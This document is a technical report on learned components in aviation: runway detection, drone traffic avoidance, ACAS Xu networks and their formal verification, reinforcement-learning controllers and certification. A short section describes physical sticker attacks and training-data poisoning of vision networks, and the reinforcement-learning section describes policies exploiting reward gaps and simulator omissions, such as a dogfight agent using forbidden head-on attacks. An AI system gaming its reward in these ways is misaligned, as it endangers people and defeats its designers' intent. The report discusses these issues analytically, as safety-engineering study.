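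| Vero Beach 12R | None | Evening | Good guidance, with distance and height slightly too low |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | Around sunset | Guidance began 1.4 nautical miles out at first, and later as the light faded |
| Melbourne 9L | 4 | Day, then dusk | Good guidance by day; no detection at dusk |

On the first approach, the system's guidance stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite position most of the way. In the two failures at Vero Beach, the camera detected a parallel runway first. The system reported high uncertainty and gave no guidance, which is safe if the pilot can see the runway but a poor result for a backup. The readings on runway 12R were low because the database had the runway's width slightly wrong.

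Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The FAA pilots were less satisfied with the evening flight and noted that the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The dusk landing was outside the system's stated operating conditions, but the failure shows that those conditions are much narrower than the ones in which a pilot can land.

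The trial used unfinished equipment. The check for unfamiliar images was switched off, and the slow onboard computer could run the detector only once every 1.4 seconds. The trial also included far too few approaches to establish a failure rate. Even if 20 independent approaches produced no misleading guidance, the true rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

### Runway detection in 2026

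Much of the public research since then uses LARD, a collection of labelled runway images first released in 2023. Most of the original images came from Google Earth and some from real landing footage, and they covered only airports with a single runway. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) compared the training images with a stated operational design domain for landing and found that only 7,868 of 12,212, or 64%, fell inside it. A network trained on all of these images would have learned partly from conditions in which it was not meant to operate.

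*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) replaced these images with about 110,000 new ones from three sources based on satellite pictures and two flight simulators. The new images cover 260 of the world's busiest airports, many with several runways, and about half of the airports are reserved for testing.

The usual score for a detector is its average precision, which combines how many runways it finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true one enough, where overlap is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A current detector scored 96.7% when the required overlap was one half, and 81.2% when it was three quarters. Small runways explain part of the drop, since placing a box seven pixels wide one pixel too far to the side reduces its overlap to 6/8, or three quarters.

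These scores cover only the detector, which is the first network in the chain. A loose box may be good enough for cropping the picture, but the next network still has to measure the runway. The scores also do not mean that the detector finds 96.7% of runways, and they do not show whether its misses cluster.

Bougacha and colleagues also tested runways just outside the stated approach conditions. A detector trained only on runways inside the conditions found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways. When the researchers added such borderline cases to the training data, it found 7,808. Its score on the intended runways fell from 96.7% to 87.0%, largely because the extra runways counted as false detections. Whether they are errors depends on how the detector is used. Detecting every runway in view might help a pilot, but it could lead an automatic landing system to select the wrong one.

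Unfamiliar imagery remains a problem. A detector trained only on images from the X-Plane flight simulator worked well on X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources, although all five showed the same runways. Training on all the sources gave the best average result. Every image in this benchmark is artificial and shows good weather in daylight, so the scores probably overstate how well a detector would work on a real approach through haze.

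### Keeping straight on the ground

After touchdown, the aircraft has to follow the centreline. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues studied this task for the FAA using a hypothetical system. Three cameras each feed a network that estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle of its nose. The flight management computer combines the results and tells the autopilot how to steer.

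The tiny network reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels and has four layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons. Its training data consist of 179,327 images from X-Plane, all showing one runway in Washington state. The table gives the average squared error on new images for networks trained on images from different times of day. The figures add errors in metres to errors in degrees, so they are meaningful only when compared with each other.

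| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Mixed training data help a lot, but the error at night is still four to six times as large as by day. Using three cameras does not solve this, because darkness affects all of them. The results also do not show how the network would perform at another airport, and the LARD experiments give reason to doubt a network trained only on X-Plane images.

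Paul and colleagues class both wrong steering data and a complete loss of data as catastrophic, which limits how much a filter for unfamiliar images can help. If the system rejects an image on approach, the pilot has time to go around. But during an automatic landing roll with no pilot, rejecting the images from all three cameras would leave the aircraft without steering data at high speed.

### Finding other aircraft

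Other aircraft are harder to detect than runways, which are large and in known locations, because an aircraft may be only a few pixels across and can appear anywhere in the image. If two aircraft are on a collision course at steady speeds, each also stays at almost the same place in the other's view and grows slowly at first. A detector that looks for movement against the background therefore has the least movement to detect in the most dangerous cases.

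ViSafe, a system built by Kapoor and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, detects traffic using only cameras and steers a drone away from it. One network aligns two successive frames to remove the effect of the camera's movement. Another detects aircraft and estimates their distance, and a third rejects false detections. Conventional software then tracks each aircraft and calculates a turn to avoid a collision.

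To track an aircraft with 95% probability, ViSafe needs an image of it about 14 pixels across. Its cameras can provide this at a range of up to about 163 times the aircraft's size, measured diagonally from the front. The larger of the two test drones came within range at 525 metres, which left 13 seconds before a head-on collision at a closing speed of 40 metres per second. By the same ratio, a light aeroplane with an 11-metre wingspan would come within range at 1.8 kilometres, which would leave about 17 seconds at a closing speed of 200 knots.

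The researchers simulated 12,000 encounters in which the drone would have come dangerously close to the other aircraft if it had taken no action. ViSafe's results depended mainly on whether the other aircraft was above or below the horizon:

| Other aircraft | Close encounters in simulation | Close encounters in comparable flight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Above the horizon | 605 of 6,000 (10%) | 0 of 6 |
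| Below the horizon | 5,466 of 6,000 (91%) | 4 of 6 |

In simulation, the system prevented hardly any of the encounters in which it saw the other aircraft from above, against fields, trees and buildings. The few flight tests gave similar results, although ViSafe kept its distance in both runs at the highest closing speed, 144 kilometres per hour. Kapoor and colleagues write that it "consistently ensures self-separation across diverse scenarios", but the results in their table contradict this. They also describe the avoidance software as provably safe, but acknowledge that the proof requires perception that never misses an aircraft.

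Software that cleans up a detector's output can also hide a hazard. Suppose a tracker receives eight frames a second and, to avoid false alarms, reports an aircraft only after six matching detections. If the estimated position jumps every half second, the tracker treats each jump as a new object and starts counting again. The network could then detect the aircraft in every frame without the pilot getting a warning. Macrae found this kind of hazard masking in the Uber crash, where each new label erased the pedestrian's movement history. A network that rejects false detections can also hide an aircraft if it mistakes a distant glider for a bird. Testing the detector alone would not reveal either problem.

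### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can try to change what the camera sees or tamper with the training data. The first kind of attack can work outside the laboratory. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put stickers on a stop sign and made a network misread it in 85% of video frames from a moving car. The figure does not transfer to runways, because that network only had to name a sign, while a landing system views a much larger object from changing distances and combines many frames. Corrupted training data are harder to notice afterwards, because the finished network may behave normally except in the situations the attacker chose. Bougacha and colleagues mention research that uses LARD to study attacks when several organisations train a detector jointly and each has to trust data it cannot inspect.

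Developers can train on deliberately disturbed images and record where every image came from. A stronger defence is to compare the camera's result with independent information. Daedalean's design uses a rough position from satellite navigation and motion sensors to check whether the aircraft is where a landing makes sense, which would expose a false runway in the wrong place. But a satellite outage removes the check's main source of position just when the camera is supposed to be the backup. Motion sensors can estimate position alone only for a while, because their errors accumulate.

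### What accident investigators have found

Delivery drones have no pilot on board to notice an obstacle. Several accidents have involved Amazon's MK30 drone, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has not attributed any of the cases below to a learned component.

In December 2024, two Amazon MK30 drones shut down their propellers in midair during tests in Oregon and fell. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) reported that faulty readings from lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had made the software register a landing. It also reported that an update had made the sensors more easily confused by rain, and that an earlier model had carried a backup sensor. However, according to Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's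 *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* quotes the NTSB's probable cause for one of the drones as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The OECD's *Amazon Drone Incident* (2025), a public database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributed the incident to an "AI malfunction". The NTSB's finding does not support that label, because an altitude error after an update can just as easily come from conventional code.

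A collision during a test in February 2025 more closely resembled a failure of perception. Staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and hit the cart. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the MK30's failure to stay clear of an obstacle. It does not establish whether the MK30 failed to detect the cart or detected it and descended anyway.

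The best-known case happened in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, gives the sequence. Amazon's ground crew checked the area for obstacles at about 6:58 a.m. Workers raised a mobile crane to about 197 feet between 7:30 and 8:00. At 9:49 an MK30 on a route planned at about 200 feet hit the crane. A second MK30 left the delivery centre seven minutes later and hit the same crane at 9:58, according to the other NTSB Reports entry. Nobody was hurt.

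The investigators' account covers the crane, the ground checks and the flight paths, but includes no probable cause or information on whether the drones' sensors detected the crane. It therefore does not establish whether a learned component was at fault. The ground procedure had an obvious gap in any case, since the next check was not due until about midday. The second collision also raises the question of why departures continued after the first. The pilots' association AOPA saw signs of a "systemic problem", Flying reported. Amazon cited its own internal review and planned to resume flights two days after the collisions (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

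On 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a fibre-optic cable and a garage in a Detroit suburb as it climbed away from a delivery, then got tangled in power lines. Five days later, Gil (2026) reported in *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* that the FAA was investigating and the NTSB had not yet decided whether to. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* lists both agencies as investigating. Thin cables are hard for a camera to detect, but that alone doesn't show what caused this crash. To determine whether a learned component contributed, investigators would need the drone's recorded images and the network's output for each one, as well as the flight path.

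## Learned collision avoidance and flight control

On airliners, TCAS II uses hand-written rules to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid traffic it has detected. Its intended successor, ACAS X, takes its advice from a large table computed in advance. Nothing in the table is learned, but it is too big for most avionics, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in a thousandth of the space. These networks are unusually easy to check because engineers know the right answer at millions of points.

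### A table of expected costs

ACAS X treats an encounter as a Markov decision process, a model in which the next situation depends only on the present one, the action taken and chance. Its designers set a high cost for a near mid-air collision and low costs for disturbing the crew. A computer then works backwards from the end of the encounter and calculates what each advisory should cost in each situation:

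*Q*(*s*, *a*) = cost(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × min *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

Here *s* is the present situation, *a* is the advisory, and *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the chance that situation *s′* comes next. The minimum is taken over the advisories available at that next step, so the formula assumes the system will keep choosing well. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advisory with the lowest cost.

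Suppose that a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert carries a penalty of 0.010. Without an alert, the chance of a near collision is 3%, so the expected penalty is 0.030. With an alert, the chance falls to 1.5%, so the expected penalty is 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.025. This is lower, so the system issues the alert.

The version for drones, ACAS Xu, can also advise turns. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes its table for turns, which has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are "clear of conflict" and turns to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second. The table holds a value for each advisory at each of 120 million combinations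 of inputs, or 600 million numbers in all. It fills more than 2 gigabytes, even after its designers had reduced it by a factor of 180. Julian and colleagues estimated that older certified computers could hold about 120 megabytes.

The system needs the costs themselves as well as the name of the best advisory. Because sensors are imprecise, it averages the costs over several possible positions of the other aircraft, weighted by how likely each position is. When there are several intruders, it combines the costs for each.

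### Replacing the table with networks

Julian and colleagues first trained a single network with about 600,000 parameters (2.4 megabytes). In 1.5 million simulated encounters, it led to 18% fewer near collisions than the table but took 50 times as long to answer. This was too slow, because the system has one second between advisories and may have to deal with 30 intruders. Removing connections did not help enough, because the errors had doubled by the time 60% were gone.

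The researchers then split the task across 45 small networks, one for each combination of nine vertical time bands and five previous advisories. Each network had about 11,000 parameters and six hidden layers of 45 neurons each. Only one network runs in any given situation, so the set was slightly faster than the table.

A network only approximates the costs, and in the worked example the costs of alerting and not alerting differ by only 0.005. If the network puts the cost of the alert at 0.0301, an error of 0.0051, "no alert" has the lower estimated cost and the aircraft gets no alert. Two errors of 0.0026 in opposite directions have the same effect. An error of 0.1 does no harm if it raises the estimated cost of an advisory that is already the worse choice. The average error is therefore a poor guide to how often the network gives the wrong advice.

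For this reason Julian and colleagues changed the cost function used in training to penalise the network more heavily for overestimating the cost of the best advisory or underestimating the cost of the others. The large network reproduced 72–74% of the table's turn advisories when trained with an ordinary squared error, and 90–94% with the new function. Over all situations, its advisories differed from the table's 2% of the time. Those of decision trees, which are easier to read, differed more than 6% of the time even when the trees took up 100 megabytes.

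The small networks still needed repairs, as 10 million simulated encounters showed:

| Version | Near collisions | Encounters with an alert | Encounters with a reversed turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 1,472 | 67.1% | 2.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1,846 | 56.7% | 4.8% |
| After the first repair | 1,564 | 61.0% | 4.4% |
| After the second repair | 1,451 | 65.1% | 3.1% |

The first version of the network caused 25% more near collisions than the table. One reason was a penalty that the table adds for ending an alert while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty starts abruptly at the edge of a region, but a small network is a continuous function and turns the jump into a gradual change. The researchers removed the penalty from the training data and had conventional code add it to the network's output.

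The second problem was that the new cost function widened the gap between the best and second-best advisories, so the small adjustments that designers later apply to the costs no longer changed the network's choice. Including those adjustments in training fixed most of this. The final networks had 21 fewer near collisions than the table, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and they reversed their turn advisories more often.

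A network can outperform the table it was trained on because the table is exact only at its grid points. Between them, ACAS Xu uses the nearest point, while a network's output changes smoothly, which is sometimes better. This result comes from simulation, though, and even 10 million simulated encounters could miss a small region where the network is badly wrong.

### Proving a property of a network

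Formal verification can cover such a region completely. Engineers state a property that the output must satisfy for every input in the region, for example that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead. A program called a solver then looks for a counterexample. If it can show that none exists, the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region.

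This is hard because the network has a different formula for each pattern of on and off neurons. A solver can split the problem by assuming first that a neuron is off and then that it is on. In the worst case it has to go through every pattern, but in practice most of them never arise. Take a network with one input *x* between 0 and 1 and the output

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) + max(0, 1 − 3*x*)

and suppose that *y* must never exceed 1. Each neuron alone can reach 1, so simple bounds allow *y* to be as high as 2. The solver therefore splits on the first neuron. If it is off, *y* equals the second neuron's output, which is at most 1. If it is on, *x* is at least 0.5, and this forces the second neuron off, so *y* = 2*x* − 1, which is again at most 1. One split has proved the property, without going through all four combinations.

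Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built a solver on this principle and applied it to 45 prototype ACAS Xu networks with 300 neurons each. Reluplex first lets neurons break the on-off rule, then repairs them one at a time, splitting on a neuron only after five failed repairs. Splitting on about a tenth of the neurons often settled the state of all the others.

| Property | Networks tested | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
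|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, slower intruder: the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| Consistent advice in one region (four properties) | 1 each | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
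| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The 41 proofs in the first row took four and a half days of computing in total. In the second row, 35 networks failed, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. They may well have been right, but if engineers can drop a requirement when a network fails it, somebody has to check that they had a good reason. Proofs also cover only the properties that somebody thought to state.

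Verification tools have since become much faster. In annual competitions in the early 2020s, the best settled all 186 questions in a standard set about these networks, with a limit of about two minutes for each. The networks are still used as a test, and all 45 are included in the tests of *MUC-G4* (2025), a method for verifying networks again after compression. In November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extended the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks, the usual type for images. Tools have improved less at handling large networks. A 2023 comparison of verification tools for collision avoidance, which Christensen and colleagues summarise, found none that could both settle every question and handle large networks.

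When the input is a camera image, the property to be proved is also hard to state, because "runway in view" does not correspond to a range of input values as "intruder straight ahead" does. Engineers can still prove that small changes in brightness do not alter the answer for a particular image. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but it recommended no particular tool.

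### The arithmetic behind a proof

Rounding errors can invalidate a mathematical proof, but solvers usually run at least ten times slower with exact fractions, so Reluplex used ordinary rounded arithmetic. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one in a million. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a wrong result less likely but still possible.

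The computer on the aircraft also rounds, possibly in a different way. If it stores numbers in 16 bits, neighbouring values near 0.025 are about 0.000015 apart. Costs of 0.025000 and 0.025001 then become the same number, and the choice between the two advisories depends on how the program breaks ties. A proof that one cost is lower than the other is reliable only if the margin exceeds the total rounding error that can build up through the network.

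### From one answer to a whole encounter

Even a perfect proof about a network covers only one advisory at a time, while an encounter lasts perhaps 40 seconds and includes 40 advisories. Suppose that the intruder is straight ahead and that a network advises a strong left turn, then a strong right turn, alternating every second. The network never reports "clear of conflict", so it satisfies the property that Reluplex proved, but the aircraft's heading only swings back and forth by three degrees and the aircraft flies almost straight at the intruder. Using 45 networks adds a further complication, because each advisory helps determine which network gives the next one.

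A proof about the encounter has to include the motion of both aircraft. Engineers start with a set of possible positions and speeds and work out every advisory that the network could give anywhere in the set. They then calculate where the aircraft could be a second later and repeat. The calculated set has to contain every real possibility, so it usually includes some impossible ones too, and these accumulate with each step. The encounter is safe if the set never includes a near collision. Any near collision that does appear may be a real danger or a result of the approximation.

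Researchers have completed such proofs for HCAS and VCAS, two simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance. The proofs depend on assumptions about how quickly the pilot responds and how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, so they no longer apply if an intruder turns harder than the model allows.

### Safety nets

Ten properties leave most of a network's answers unchecked. Christensen and colleagues, whose safety nets came up earlier as a way of checking every grid point, tried to match the whole of the HCAS and VCAS tables. Their method has four steps:

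1. They train each network on every point in the table. There is no separate test set, because the network is supposed to memorise.
2. They run the finished network on every point and note where its advisory is wrong.
3. They store those points with the right advisories in a small correction table.
4. In flight, the system rounds the measured situation to the nearest grid point and looks for it in the correction table. If it finds no entry, it runs the network.

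A more accurate network needs fewer corrections but may take up more memory. To find the best balance, the researchers compared 120 network designs and trained each five times. Networks with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons did best. Training the networks only to name the best advisory, not to reproduce the costs, also helped. For small networks, this reduced the share of points that needed correcting by a factor of ten or more.

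| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections, roughly | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

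Both systems would fit into a modern flight management computer with 512 megabytes. On a desktop processor, both run thousands of times faster than the required one answer per second, but avionics hardware is much slower.

A safety net guarantees that the combined system makes no errors at any grid point. This guarantee does not depend on the usual statistical bounds on a model's errors, which are too loose to be useful for large networks. It would hold even for a poor network, but the correction table would be larger.

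The memory savings are less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table would need, but the HCAS and VCAS tables are far smaller. HCAS has about 2.2 million grid points, so storing the best advisory for each in one byte would take 2.1 MiB, less than half as much as the safety net. The same kind of table for VCAS would take 35 MiB, compared with 223 MiB for its safety net. The researchers estimate that more compact storage could reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but a plain table with half a byte per point would need only 17 MiB.

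For these two systems, the networks save storage only if the costs must be stored too, and the chosen networks do not reproduce them. A real ACAS Xu uses the costs to allow for sensor errors and to handle several intruders.

HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. With the full range of speeds and distances, each subsystem of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points. If the networks still got 0.35% wrong, each subsystem would need 4.2 million corrections, compared with 7,500 for all 40 HCAS networks together. Christensen and colleagues accept that a production version would be much larger and describe their work as a demonstration of the method.

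The other weakness is rounding to the grid. HCAS divides bearings into steps of nine degrees, each about 3,100 feet wide at a distance of 20,000 feet. The guarantee does not establish that the advisory for the nearest grid point is also right for an aircraft halfway between two points. An earlier safety net, from 2021, did better because its developers used formal verification to check 304,000 boxes covering the space between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft with no vertical separation left.

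Safety nets suit functions with a few numerical inputs and a trusted table of right answers. If the table's designers set the costs badly, the safety net will reproduce the table's bad answers.

### When a reward replaces a requirement

A cost function can produce unwanted behavior even without a neural network. An earlier ACAS Xu table too often declared an aircraft clear of conflict and then alerted again during the same encounter. Each advisory was optimal under the cost function, but the sequence was undesirable, and the designers had to change the table.

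Reinforcement learning makes this problem harder to spot. Developers use it when they can neither calculate a table nor collect examples of correct actions. A controller, called a policy, tries out actions in a simulator and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected total

E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count less. Nobody tells the policy which action was right. The reward is the only statement of what the developers want.

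A delivery drone might have to stay at least 50 metres away from buildings. In conventional software, this would be a requirement. For reinforcement learning, a developer might instead deduct one point per second of flight and 20 points for each violation. A route that respects the limit and takes 90 seconds scores −90. A shortcut that takes 60 seconds but breaks the limit once scores −80, so the training favours the shortcut.

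Raising the penalty to 1,000 points rules out that shortcut but not every risky one. If flying through a gap between two buildings leads to a violation on 2% of flights, the policy loses 60 points for time and an average of 20 for violations, which again makes −80. A policy can therefore still make up for occasional violations by saving enough time. If the developer raises the penalty further, the policy may learn to avoid buildings so thoroughly that it never delivers anything.

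*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) explains that maximising expected reward does not by itself make individual decisions safe. So-called safe reinforcement learning adds constraints to training. A simple version looks for the highest reward among policies whose expected number of safety violations stays below a fixed limit. This separates safety from speed, and a reviewer can judge the limit on its own. But the constraint applies to an average over simulated flights, so it still allows rare violations, and its value depends on the simulator.

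A policy can also exploit a simulator's omissions. If the simulated control surfaces respond instantly and never wear out, a policy may learn to flick them back and forth many times a second. This doesn't reduce its reward in simulation, but a real actuator would lag behind the commands and soon overheat.

A learned policy's estimate of its own success does not account for hazards that its reward omits. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes a frozen policy that recommends clearances to a controller. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect, and the designers suggest showing this estimate as a measure of confidence. If the reward ignores wake turbulence, the controller may be shown high confidence in a clearance that sends a light aircraft into the wake of a heavy one.

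Engineers can calculate how much delay a traditional autopilot tolerates before it starts to oscillate, because it multiplies errors in height or heading by a few fixed numbers. Such calculations are much harder for a learned policy with thousands of parameters. Calculating these limits does not prevent every accident, even in conventional systems. Sweden's Gripen fighter crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 after its conventional control software and its pilots' inputs combined to produce growing oscillations.

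### Learned controllers in the air

Military research produced the best-known flights. In 2020, a learned agent won all five simulated fights against an experienced F-16 pilot in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The agent relied on head-on gun attacks, which training rules forbid because the aircraft could collide, but it lost nothing by risking a collision in a simulator.

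DARPA and the US Air Force then put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in that final month it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at speeds of up to 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch the agents off but did not need to during the dogfights.

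These flights showed that policies trained in simulation can control a fast jet close to another aircraft. Twenty-one flights are far too few to estimate how often the policies fail, especially because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the series.

Learned agents have since flown other aircraft. In May and June 2025, Saab made three flights with a Gripen E in which Centaur, an agent from the German company Helsing, manoeuvred the aircraft in simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. In April 2025, a racing drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi, using a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors. A racing drone can crash without hurting anyone, so its developers can accept risks that an airline could not.

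Smaller studies are more informative about what goes wrong. Senczyszyn (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process*, tested a learned controller that had to keep a minimum separation. It succeeded in every run under the original conditions, in 90% of runs with a new type of obstacle, and in only 55% of runs in heavy wind. After the developers added wind to the training, the success rate in wind rose to 95%.

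This is another case of distribution shift. Retraining worked about as well as one could hope, but it still leaves one failure in 20. The developers would also have to repeat the tests in calm air and with the new obstacle afterward. Senczyszyn lists a better reward and limits on the controller as further remedies.

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes real flights in which a policy steered a small aeroplane towards virtual targets. Once a policy had reached stationary targets in flight, the researchers stopped improving it and used it for all further experiments so that the results would be comparable. They later fixed a bug in the training simulator, and the policy performed worse in the corrected version than its training results had suggested.

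The researchers take this as evidence of "the robustness of the RL policy", since it flew successfully despite the bug. That is a fair reading, but the episode also shows that flights can succeed without exposing a mistake in the training environment. In reinforcement learning, the simulator and the reward together serve as a specification, so a bug in either is a design error, even if every line of code on the aircraft is correct. Changing the policy's inputs or training programme to fix it usually means hours of training from scratch.

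### Reinforcement learning in EASA's Issue 3

Proposed Issue 3 of EASA's concept paper extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit store of knowledge. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, Issue 3 applies learning assurance to training scenarios as well as data, so both must be complete and representative.

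For the controller in Senczyszyn's study, developers would state the strongest permitted wind in the operational design domain and train the controller in wind up to that limit. The domain also substitutes for traceability, because developers can at least establish whether a policy acted under conditions they had declared and tested.

The new numbering of the objectives suggests where reinforcement learning needs separate treatment. In Christensen and colleagues' examples, the objectives for checking a trained model against its requirements and for verifying how well it generalises have the prefix "SU", apparently for supervised and unsupervised learning. An objective on the completeness of verification has the prefix "SUR", which seems to include reinforcement learning. This division would make sense, because a supervised model has a right answer for each test image, while a policy can reach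 its goal by many sequences of actions. Developers therefore have to judge a policy on whole simulated flights.

Many learned controllers would belong to EASA's Level 3, the level with full authority, because a person cannot approve each movement of a control surface. The proposal describes two kinds of oversight for such systems. Under remote oversight, a person steps in when the system raises an alert, and under delegated oversight, an independent technical system supervises instead. Both depend on something outside the controller to detect that it has gone wrong.

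The most debatable idea is "net safety benefit". Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when a function fails and given no credit for accidents the function prevents. Under the proposal, a developer who shows that a system makes flying safer overall could lower the system's required assurance level by one step, though not for failures that could be catastrophic. An EASA board would decide each case. Developers could gather evidence in shadow operations, in which the system runs during real flights without controlling anything.

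Collision avoidance is an obvious candidate for the reduction, since a pilot without it can only spot other aircraft by eye. But wrong advice can also cause a collision, and such a failure may count as catastrophic and rule out the reduction. Shadow operations would not establish how often this happens either, because if the system advises a turn that nobody flies, the recording does not show how the other pilot would have reacted to it.

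## Installing a trained model on an aircraft and updating it

Developers train a model in a software framework such as Keras or PyTorch, usually on powerful graphics processors. Aircraft computers can rarely run the same software, so developers translate the model into a form they can run. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA expects developers to document each step of the translation and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour. A faithful copy must also produce its outputs on time and keep working despite radiation and after updates.

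### From the training computer to the aircraft

Developers first export the model to a neutral file format, often ONNX, which lists its operations and parameters. They also choose a number format, which may use fewer bits than the one used in training. A code generator converts the model to C source code, and a compiler turns this into instructions for a processor suitable for avionics.

The ONNX file does not specify all of the arithmetic. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, and ONNX does not define the result of adding 1 to 127. One computer may return 127 while another returns −128.

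The order of operations matters too. A 32-bit floating-point number has about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, neighbouring values are eight apart, so 100,000,001 rounds to 100,000,000. As a result,

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A neuron adds up many products. A processor that adds them in parallel groups uses a different order from one that adds them one by one. Some processors also have an instruction called fused multiply-add, which calculates *x* × *y* + *z* and rounds only at the end. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 rounds to 1.02, and subtracting 1.02 leaves zero. The fused instruction keeps the full product, 1.0201, and returns 0.0001.

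Such differences are usually harmless, but somebody has to show that they are. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, propose a way to do so without repeating every test on the aircraft's computer. Data scientists test the trained model against true values, using limits slightly stricter than the requirements. The engineers who install it then check only that its outputs stay close to those of the trained model. For the largest error, the reasoning is

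|truth − installed| ≤ |truth − trained| + |trained − installed|

If the requirement allows an error of 1.0 and the trained model's largest error is 0.55, installation must add no more than 0.45. Engineers can check that the added error stays within this limit without knowing any true values.

The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, distinguish four levels at which two versions of a model can match: the mathematics, the number format, the order of operations and the exact use of the hardware. A match at the fourth level makes every output identical, bit for bit. They tested two models for helicopters, one that estimates weight and one that estimates loads on the aircraft. They ran the 32-bit versions on an avionics processor and the versions in smaller number formats on an ordinary server.

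| Number format | Largest change in weight model (limit 0.008) | Largest change in load model (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| bfloat16 (wider range, fewer digits) | 0.02, fails | 0.01, fails |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01, fails |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fails | 0.03, fails |
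| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fails | 0.1, fails |

The two limits come from R², the share of the variation in the true values that a model explains, and both are too high. The formula behind them assumes that rounding shifts every answer by the same amount in the same direction. R² falls faster if rounding pushes overestimates up and underestimates down. In that case, the published errors give a limit of about 0.003 for both models. The 32-bit versions still pass easily, but the 16-bit floating-point weight model is right at the limit. The paper also rejects the two load-model formats with a change of 0.01, even though 0.01 is below its own limit. The stricter limit would justify rejecting them.

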